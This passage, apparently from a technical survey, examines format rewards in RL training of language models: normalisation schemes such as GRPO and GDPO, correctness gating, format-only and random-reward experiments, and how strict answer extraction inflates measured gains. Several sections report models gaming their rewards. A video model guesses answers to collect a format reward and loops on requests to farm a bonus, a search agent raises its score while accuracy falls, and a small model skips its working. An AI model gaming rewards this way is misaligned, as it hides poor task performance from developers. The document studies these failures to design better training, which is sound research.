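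One remedy, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This also removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. The all-wrong group then gives advantages of ±0.5 if format is worth 1 point and ±0.05 if it is worth 0.1. The original group of eight, under the additive reward, gives +1, 0, 0 and −1. The format weight now affects the size of the advantages, as intended, but so does any accidental difference in scale between the rewards.

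### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed another remedy. GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. Instead of adding up the rewards and then normalising the total, it calculates a separate advantage for each reward within the group, and only then applies the weights and adds:

A = w_answer × A_answer + w_format × A_format

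A last step standardises these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that their scale doesn't grow as developers add more rewards.

GDPO was originally proposed because GRPO discards information. With two rollouts and two one-point rewards, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the gap is twice as large in the second case. GDPO gives the two cases different advantages. It also solves the vanishing-weight problem. If all eight answers are wrong, A_answer is zero for every rollout, A_format is ±1, and a weight of 0.1 reduces A_format to ±0.1 before the batch step.

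However, the batch step can undo this. If every answer in the batch is wrong and half the answers in each group are correctly formatted, every sum is ±0.1, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation restores ±1. So the protection depends on having enough questions in the batch that the model sometimes gets right.

GDPO doesn't determine which reward matters more either. With equal weights, the rollouts in the group of eight get about +2.07, 0, 0 and −2.07, so the formatted wrong answer and the unformatted right one still tie. The tie is exact because the group has as many formatted rollouts as wrong answers. If only one of the eight were formatted, with a wrong answer, and five of the others were right, the formatted wrong answer would get 2.65 − 1.29 = +1.36, compared with 0.77 − 0.38 = +0.40 for an unformatted right answer. Separate normalisation gives a larger advantage for earning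 whichever reward is rarer in the group, and early in training that may well be the format reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, where a model must put its reasoning, its calls to outside programs and its response between the right tags. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with four rollouts per question and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
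|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model learned to make better tool calls but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scale of the rewards probably contributed too, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The result shows that removing the division from an existing recipe can harm format learning, but not that it always will. GDPO did better than ordinary GRPO on both measures, though its advantage was smaller in the 3B model, with 40.87% against 39.20% for accuracy and 82.23% against 81.64% for format.

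Other researchers have started to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a search agent. Verma tried four versions of his own closely related scheme, which has the same initials, on a search agent with several rewards, and none beat a single gated reward. He argues that the rewards rose and fell together, so normalising them separately gave the model contradictory signals. But one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so his results are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general.

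### Why format often comes first

Format is usually easier to learn than the task. A model can satisfy a format check on every question with the same small change, such as putting the final answer in a box, whereas each kind of problem may need different reasoning. Early in training, many groups also have all wrong answers but different formats, and in those groups an additive reward trains only format.

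In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) observed this order when they trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes in JSON. The model learned to produce valid syntax in roughly the first 100 steps, and the accuracy of the content rose more gradually over the next 150. They describe this as a curriculum that emerged without a schedule. However, they had given the structural rewards higher weights to make the model learn syntax before content, so the order was at least partly built in.

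The mathematics experiments in *GDPO* are a cleaner test, although the easy reward there was for length. A 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model could earn one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. In a 7B model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long. The effect was clear only when the weight fell to 0.25. Developers who want format to be a minor consideration may need to give it a much smaller weight than they expect, and should check what the model learns.

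### After every rollout complies

The training signal for format disappears once every rollout in a group is correctly formatted. Adding a point to every reward raises the mean by a point, so each advantage stays the same. If all eight rollouts in the example were formatted correctly and five had the right answer, the strict, lenient, additive and gated rewards would all give right answers an advantage of +0.77 and wrong ones −1.29. The format-only reward would give every rollout an advantage of zero.

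If the answers are also all wrong, the model learns nothing from the additive reward. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports a run in which the reward for exactly matching the reference answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps. The model could get at most 0.2 points, all for format, and had no signal to improve its answers. The researchers then switched to a reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words, and by step 5 different answers were getting different rewards.

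A format reward continues to penalise lapses after the model has learned the format. If seven of eight rollouts comply and one does not, a format-only reward gives the lapse an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. At a format rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a lapse, so this correction is rare, but it becomes more frequent if compliance falls.

A lenient answer reward provides no such correction. A right answer earns the same reward with or without the requested marker, so the model's format can drift as training changes the weights for other reasons. Training can also push the model away from the format. Suppose that the group again has three formatted rollouts and five right answers, but now only one of the formatted answers is right, along with four of the five unformatted ones. Under the lenient reward, the average advantage is −0.60 for the formatted rollouts and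 +0.36 for the unformatted ones. The model learns to avoid the format because the format happened to accompany wrong answers, perhaps because the model tends to use boxes when it skips the working. The reference-copy penalty would slow such changes, but some recipes omit it, including the one Yang and colleagues used for Guided-RLVR.

Strict rewards protect only the format they check. If training always takes the answer from the last box, the model gets no reward when it fails to box its answer, but nothing maintains its ability to put an answer after four hash signs when a user asks for that. Chang and colleagues measured drops in format adherence, which suggests that this matters in practice.

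A model can learn one property of a format without learning a related one. Hu and Wu removed their rewards one at a time. Without the reward for parseable JSON, the share of valid outputs fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for including the required fields, 90.5% of outputs were still valid JSON, but many lacked required fields, and structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%.

### Paying for format only when the answer is right

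Some developers have stopped rewarding format on its own because their models learned to collect the reward without doing the task. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames rather than hundreds, and can request more from a particular stretch of the video or look up which frame corresponds to a given time. Each request has to follow a fixed syntax.

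At first, He and colleagues included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward. They wanted the model to request frames, but it quickly stopped doing so. Answering immediately, even with a guess, safely earned the format reward, whereas every request risked a syntax error and a reward of zero.

He and colleagues removed the format reward. Correct syntax was still a condition for earning the accuracy reward, as in the format × answer design, because an invalid request ended the attempt. The model also didn't have to discover the syntax by trial and error, since they had first fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples.

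He and colleagues had a similar problem with a bonus for making requests. When they gave it regardless of the answer, the model sometimes repeated the same request in a loop, and its reasoning became meaningless text. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped this. The model could still make pointless requests before answering correctly, so they added a rule-based check that set the reward to zero if, for instance, the model reasoned about one stretch of video and requested another.

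Verma draws the same lesson from simpler tasks. When problems are too hard for the model, he writes, a separate format reward can rise to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, and people mistake this for a bug in the training code. He recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right, so that wrong answers get the same reward regardless of format.

Verma's most detailed example is a 4B search agent whose reward added together terms for correct answers, use of retrieved evidence and economical searching. By step 1,000 its training score was about 0.50, but the share of its answers that were exactly correct had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the secondary terms by a gate that depends on F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. He reports that this stopped the agent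 from raising its reward while getting worse at the task.

Liu and colleagues compared gated and ungated rewards more directly in their length experiments. They trained a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model with GDPO, rewarding short responses either always (ungated) or only when the answer was correct (gated). On the 2024 AIME, gating raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. On four other mathematics benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Gating therefore traded some compliance with the length limit for accuracy, as intended, but the large gain was on a test with only 30 problems.

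Yang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they gave a bonus for reasoning that makes the model more confident in its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, giving this bonus to all rollouts instead of only successful ones reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 64.6%. A one-point difference on 500 problems could easily be due to chance.

### What gating costs

The main drawback of the format × answer reward is its sparse signal. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly but uses the requested format only 5% of the time, and that the two are unrelated. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. The chance that a group of eight contains no success is 0.975⁸, or about 82%, and such groups provide no learning signal. Even with 16 rollouts, 67% of groups contain no success. Under a lenient answer reward, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would be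 all correct or all incorrect, so the sparsity comes from the format requirement.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example of an all-or-nothing reward, although its conditions concerned the content of medical answers, not their format. Only 21 of 6,000 responses received a non-zero reward, and responses that met about 90% of the weighted criteria got zero. With six responses per group, at most 21 of the 1,000 groups could have affected the model. A reward with partial credit gave a non-zero score to 62.2% of responses.

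Rewarding a right answer wherever it appears, and adding a format bonus only when the answer is right, avoids much of this problem because the model can learn from its unformatted right answers. But it learns the format only on questions it can solve. If another program has to read every response, a malformed wrong answer may still crash it, and a gated reward does not train the model to avoid that. The gate also does not help if correct answers are too rare. In that case, Verma suggests supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier questions before gating. If the model can do the task but rarely uses the marker, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the format is probably the most direct solution.

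A softer gate is another option. In *SpatialCORE* (2026), a model that answers questions about images gets the full reward for locating objects correctly if its final answer is right, and part of that reward if the answer is wrong. If the same rule gave correct formatting a bonus of 1 point in right answers and 0.25 in wrong ones, the advantages in the original group would be +1.46 for formatted right answers, +0.13 for unformatted right answers, −0.88 for the formatted wrong answer and −1.21 for unformatted wrong answers. Every right answer would have a higher advantage than every wrong one, and the wrong answers would still provide a small training signal for format.

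If all the answers are wrong and half the rollouts are formatted, though, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.25 points back into ±1. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding its bonus for unusual solutions after the normalisation, and only to correct responses. A format bonus of 0.1 added the same way would stay at 0.1 when every answer is right and disappear when every answer is wrong.

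## Training on format alone

A strict answer reward trains a model on format and correctness together, while a format-only reward ignores whether the answer is correct. If accuracy still rises with a format-only reward, either the model is now putting correct answers it already produced where the extractor can read them, or learning the format has made it produce more correct answers.

### Rewarding any non-empty box

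In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They used the same training problems in each run and changed only the reward. One run rewarded correct answers. Another rewarded any response with at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, whether or not the answer inside was correct. Other rewards included one for matching an answer known to be wrong and one assigned at random.

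Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Training with the true answers raised its score by 29.1 points, while the box reward raised it by 13.8, a little under half as much. Oddly, the box reward also did worse than the wrong answers, which raised the score by 24.1 points, and the coin toss, which raised it by 21.4.

The 13.8-point gain from the box reward was measured at the end of training, at step 300. At step 150, the model trained on boxes answered 71.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for the model trained on true answers. The box-trained model had gained 22 points by then, but it lost about 8 of them by step 300. The format-only reward thus reproduced about three-quarters of the gain from training on true answers at step 150 and about half at step 300.

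Other model families benefited much less. Two versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, clearly improved only when rewarded for correct answers, and the box reward made the fine-tuned version worse. Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters generally gained little from uninformative rewards or lost accuracy.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Even so, responses with Python were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After 150 steps with the box reward, 93% of responses contained Python. On the 152 questions where the model switched from prose to Python, its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. These questions account for about 83 of the 110 right answers it gained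 overall.

That is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested the effect directly. When they made the untrained model begin every response by announcing that it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The researchers also tried rewarding boxed answers only when the response contained no Python. With this restriction, the reward for boxing no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas a reward for correct answers still did.

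The last test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward that excludes Python trains the model to abandon its best method, and the resulting loss could hide a real benefit from learning to use the box. But the fine-tuned OLMo model, for which Python was the worse method, supports the general idea. It wrote Python in 98% of its responses and was right 21.0% of the time with it and 40.0% without it. The box reward alone harmed this model, but the box reward with the Python restriction raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. A format-only reward can evidently help or harm, depending on which other habits the model learns along with the format.

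### Learning to finish

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on a single well-chosen problem could work almost as well as training on 1,209. To test whether the model was learning only format, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all 1,209 problems with a reward for any answer that the checker could parse, right or wrong.

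| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 responses with a box | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 60% | 17.6% |
| Format only | 65.0% | 94% | 28.7% |
| Right answers | 73.6% | 100% | 35.9% |

Training with the format-only reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.0 points, which is 77% of the 37.6-point gain from training with right answers. The format-only reward helped much less on harder problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.7% to 8.3% with the format-only reward and to 17.1% with right answers.

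These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the format-only reward works, because Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which hides any later decline like the one in the 7B model. A second format-only run, which differed in whether the training objective encouraged varied outputs, reached 61.4%.

The untrained model was not necessarily getting the right answers all along and writing them outside the box. Wang and colleagues checked this by having QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, judge whether each response contained the right answer, boxed or not. The run they checked rewarded right answers on one problem, but it started from the same untrained model.

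For that model, QwQ-32B graded 35.8% of the 500 responses as correct, and the ordinary checker 36.0%. They disagreed on 21 responses (4.2%), so the checker must have rejected about 10 answers that QwQ-32B accepted, and accepted about 11 that QwQ-32B rejected. Moving existing answers into boxes could therefore have added only about 2 points of the 29-point improvement. Unless the checker accepted many more wrong answers after training, most of the improvement came from correct answers that the untrained model had not given.

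The same check shows why the format gain, as defined earlier, does not measure everything that format training does. Over the one-problem run, accuracy rose by 38.0 points according to the ordinary checker and by 38.8 according to QwQ-32B. The format gain is therefore −0.8 points, even though a format-only reward could produce most of a similar improvement. The subtraction counts answers that were already there and became readable, but not answers that exist only because the model learned the format.

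Less repetition is a likely source of these new answers. Wang and colleagues found that about 40% of the 1.5B model's responses to MATH-500 ended in repeated text, as did about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. A model that starts to repeat itself may run out of tokens before giving an answer. To earn the reward for a boxed answer, it has to reach the end of the problem, and some of the answers it then gives will be correct. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, so it had much less to gain from avoiding repetition.

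A rough calculation suggests that finishing more often explains most of the improvement. If every credited answer was in a box, about 60% of the untrained model's boxed answers were right (36.0 out of 59.6). At the same success rate, a model that boxed 94% of its answers would score about 57%, but the trained model scored 65.0%. The other 8 points may come from more use of Python, since Shao and colleagues found that the 1.5B model was also more accurate when it used Python (52.6%) than when it didn't (17.2%). Or the questions the model had failed to finish may have been easier than the rest.

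Wang and colleagues also got much of the improvement without rewarding answers or format. Adding one worked example to the prompt, with no training, raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 59.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 51.0% to 75.4%. Twenty steps of training that only encouraged more varied output raised the smaller model's accuracy to 63.4%. Further training of this kind made its output random and reduced its accuracy to zero. The models could clearly solve many more problems than they did at first.

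Training on correct answers raised accuracy beyond what formatting alone could. In the one-problem run, the share of responses with a boxed answer reached 97.4% by step 60 and then stopped rising, but accuracy kept rising from 69.8% to 74.0%.

### Format and length in place of answers

If rewarding format produces this much of the improvement, developers may be able to train on problems whose answers nobody knows. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested this with a reward for answers that a program could parse as mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast with this reward as with one for correct answers during the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run levelled off.

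The results on MATH-500 varied a good deal between models. The last column of the table shows the gain from the format-only reward divided by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Right answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 95% |
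| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 83% |
| Mathstral-7B, based on Mistral | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% | 123% |

OctoThinker, which was trained further after the original Llama pre-training, gained 28 points from format alone, unlike the ordinary Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested. A model's training history therefore seems to matter more than its family. Mathstral gained almost nothing from format, and DeepSeek-Math started so low that just producing readable answers would have been a large improvement.

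To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length. This reward rises until a response reaches half the maximum length and then falls, and a badly formatted response can never earn a positive total reward. The design is meant to leave room for working while discouraging responses that get cut off at the limit. When they removed the penalty for long responses, lengths quickly grew to the limit.

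With the combined reward, which doesn't require known answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 53.0% when trained on right answers. More than half of this lead comes from two extra problems on the AIME, which has only 30. Xin and colleagues report that the combined reward reached over 90% of the performance of training on right answers in every model family. That percentage compares final scores, which partly reflect what the model could do before training. Comparing only the gains from training gives 85% for OctoThinker and 78% for the 72B Qwen model.

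### When format training destroys accuracy

A small experiment in 2026 had the opposite result. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for using answer tags. The format rate rose from 0.438 to 0.967 in 20 steps and eventually reached 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 over those 20 steps and ended at 0.025. This was a single run with 50 test questions, but the drop is too large to be sampling error in the test.

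Some simple algebra helps to explain why the results differ so much. Suppose that training makes formatted responses slightly more common and changes nothing else. If f is the format rate, and a_F and a_U are the accuracies of formatted and unformatted responses, the change in accuracy is proportional to

f(1 − f)(a_F − a_U)

For the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a_F was about 60% and a_U was close to zero, because most responses without a box had no right answer, so making boxes more common was bound to help. The benefit shrinks as f approaches 1, which is roughly what happened when the format-only runs levelled off. If formatted responses are less accurate than the others, the expression is negative and the same reward lowers accuracy.

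But training does change how the model responds. With a format-only reward, a guess inside the correct tags scores as well as a careful solution, so the 0.5B model probably learned to skip its working. Skipping it also made the model more likely to reach the closing tag within the 512-token limit on responses. FrameThinker's model had learned a similar shortcut when it stopped requesting video frames.

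The 0.5B model also had less to gain, because it was already instruction-tuned and had much less mathematical skill than a model specialised in mathematics. The Qwen2.5-Math models could easily produce more boxes by finishing a worked solution. Even so, the 7B model lost 8 points in the second half of its box-only training, which may be a milder case of the same problem.

Adding answer correctness back to the reward prevented the collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, the 0.5B model's format rate rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and its accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

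### Why even a coin toss can help

The coin-toss reward is harder to explain than the box reward, because it doesn't favor boxes, Python or finished answers. Every response has an expected advantage of zero.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from GRPO's clipping, which limits each change in a token's probability to a proportion of its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance. They put this explanation in the abstract when they revised the paper in February 2026.

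Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute it. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the output more predictable, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model, because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. This is a better explanation of why a strong model might survive training on random rewards than of why it would improve.

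The dispute matters less for format-only training, because a reward for boxed answers favors some responses over others and so can change the model without any bias from clipping. When Xin and colleagues turned clipping off, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.0% with their format-and-length reward.

Another possibility is that the models had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly.

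They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have memorised. Rewarding right answers produced steady gains, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that contamination inflated the earlier gains from random rewards, as did a chat template that had lowered the base model's starting score. But the study tested only random and wrong-answer rewards, not a reward for format alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit from boxes would remain on clean problems. There is a hint in Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, which was written after their models' training data ended. Rewards other than those for true answers changed accuracy on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

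Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. After training with wrong-answer rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but the full text became less predictable, as would be expected if the model were recalling answers. Llama did not show this pattern. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this gain to format and a more standard solution structure.

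Contamination cannot be the whole explanation either, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses generated by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one only 2.9. The difference must come from what the checkpoints had learned before this training.

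Individual runs varied enormously around these averages. In one run, training with random rewards on the earlier checkpoint's responses raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the later checkpoint's average gain from this training was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can apparently move a capable model to a much better way of working, but they usually don't.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They take this as evidence that the prompt draws out existing skill. However, the instruction also asked for the answer after four hash signs, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the model learning to use that format and finish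 its responses.

The model's existing skill is the explanation that fits the widest range of results. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several surprising claims about reinforcement learning across models and tasks. Many held only if the model could already solve the problems in several attempts before reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary training on correct answers also worked on harder tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still considers the question of random rewards open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

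The best-supported explanation for the gains from format-only training is that the Qwen2.5-Math models often failed to finish their responses and did not always use the more accurate of their methods. Rewarding boxed answers encouraged the models to finish and, at least in the 7B model, to use the more accurate method. Memorisation may have supplied some of the answers in finished responses.

Researchers can guard against all these explanations by comparing their method with a run that uses random or format-only rewards, as well as with the untrained model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which tests a reward based on a judge model's confidence, did this with random rewards. Its method raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.65 points, while random rewards added a statistically insignificant 0.65. The untrained model already solved 88% of the easier problems, which left much less room for an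 uninformative reward to improve accuracy.

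## How much of a measured gain is format

Developers rarely train on format alone. The studies in this section try to measure how much of the gain from rewarding right answers comes from format. They test models on mathematics problems like those used in training. Most score the same stored responses in more than one way, and some also change the reward or examine the model's internals.

### Scoring the same responses twice

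Chang and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question. Both the prompt and the reward required the answer to follow four hash signs. They compared each trained model with its original version on the 1,319 test questions. Their strict extractor reads only an answer that follows the hash signs, while their lenient one falls back on the last number if it finds no such answer.

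| Model | Strict accuracy | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1% → 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2% → 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% → 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 | just over 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, mean of three runs | 65.6% → 85.5% | 19.9 | 4.2 | 79% |

The smaller Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. The lenient extractor found the right answer in 70.7% of the untrained model's responses, but the model often wrote it outside the required place. The nearly sevenfold rise in strict accuracy after training therefore comes partly from a change in where the model wrote its answers.

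Three of the four models probably did get slightly better at the problems. Scores from Math-Verify, which searches the whole response for an answer by its own rules, rose by 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4.1 for SmolLM2 and 3.5 to 4.4 for the three OLMo runs. The 95% intervals for these gains all excluded zero. The Math-Verify score for Qwen2.5-7B did not change. Two more training runs with that model had similar results, with strict gains of over 14 points and Math-Verify gains of less than 1.

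The change in format can be very minor. After training, the strict extractor could read 206 more of the 7B model's responses than before. About three-quarters of this improvement came from the model dropping the currency signs mentioned earlier, which had made 150 responses unreadable. A small correction to the extractor would have made those responses readable without any training.

Strict and lenient gains differed even more on 500 generated arithmetic expressions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict accuracy rose from 11.4% to 98.4%, while its lenient accuracy rose only from 98.0% to 98.4%. SmolLM2's strict accuracy rose by 54.0 points. Its lenient accuracy rose by 16.8 points with the fallback extractor but by 5.9 with Math-Verify. Math-Verify parsed more of the untrained model's answers correctly, so part of the 16.8-point gain still came from format.

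Strict scoring can also mislead developers choosing between reward designs. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on GSM8K with different combinations of rewards. Under strict scoring, a model trained with one combination of three rewards reached 58.5% accuracy, while three alternatives reached between 64.9% and 66.0%. When the researchers also accepted numbers outside the required solution tags, the three-reward model scored 67.7% and the alternatives between 66.9% and 67.3%. The three-reward model therefore solved the problems about as well as the others but used the tags less reliably.

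### How much a better prompt achieves

If a model already gives the right answer but puts it in the wrong place, a clearer prompt may be enough to fix the placement. Chang and colleagues tested this by rewording the prompt and, separately, by adding one worked example. They made each change for both the untrained and the trained model.

| Model and prompt | Strict, untrained | Strict, trained | Lenient, untrained | Lenient, trained |
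|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 11.1% | 75.4% | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded | 54.4% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one example | 55.5% | 72.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, original | 10.2% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 42.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, reworded | 36.9% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 42.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, one example | 39.7% | 43.5% | 42.5% | 43.8% |

Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's strict accuracy by 43 points, about two-thirds as much as training did with the original prompt. Training raised the model's lenient accuracy by around 4 points with all three prompts, which suggests that this small improvement is real.

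SmolLM2's gain in lenient accuracy is less convincing. With one worked example in the prompt, the untrained model had a lenient accuracy of 42.5%, almost the same as the trained model with the original prompt. With the example in place, training added only 1.4 points, and the Math-Verify interval for this gain includes zero. When the model always chose its most probable next token instead of sampling, training lowered lenient accuracy with the example by about a point. So a better prompt gives most of the improvement that SmolLM2 got from training, including the part that a lenient extractor counts as better answers.

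Du and colleagues made a similar comparison, apparently with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On GSM8K, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, and reinforcement learning without examples raised it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, worked examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Worked examples therefore produced nearly as large a gain as reinforcement learning on GSM8K, but only about a third of the gain on MATH-500.

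An understated baseline can inflate published gains in the same way. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined seven papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported lower base-model accuracies than the official figures, and Chandak and colleagues attribute the gap partly to answer format and parsing.

### What human readers found

Chang and colleagues also used their 625 blind human labels to estimate the true gains in three comparisons. Two are on GSM8K and use the small models from the tables above. The third is on MATH-500, again with a request for hash signs, and uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on GSM8K in three separate runs.

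| Comparison | Strict gain | Estimated gain in committed answers | 95% interval for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B on GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 |

The ranges again allow for unresolved labels. All three intervals for the change in answer correctness include zero, so we can't tell from the labels whether the answers improved in any of the comparisons. The strict gain was still too large in all three, as we concluded earlier for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 95% interval for the overstatement starts at 33.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is more than half of its strict gain, at 7.1 points for SmolLM2, and at 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

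On MATH-500, strict accuracy rose while the estimated share of right answers fell. A breakdown of one of the three runs suggests why. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, and the model seems to have learned to write only digits after the hash signs. This helped on the 320 MATH-500 problems whose answers are non-negative whole numbers, where right answers after the hash signs rose from 178 to 246. The other 180 problems have answers such as fractions, negative numbers and expressions. On these, the number of responses with only digits after the hash signs rose from 3 before training to 159 after, and right answers there fell from 87 to 13. In one response, the model boxed 6 + 9i and then wrote 69 after the hash signs.

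In that run the gains and losses nearly cancelled, and strict accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In the other two runs it rose by 11.0 and 15.8 points, although Math-Verify measured losses of 11.0 and 8.2 points. A model can evidently learn a narrower format than its developers intended, and its strict score can rise even when this damages some of its answers.

### Changing what the reward requires

Re-scoring can't show what caused a gain, so Chang and colleagues also trained models with a reward that still required the right answer but no longer required hash signs before it. The average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3 across three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and from 31.2 points to −0.8 across two runs with SmolLM2.

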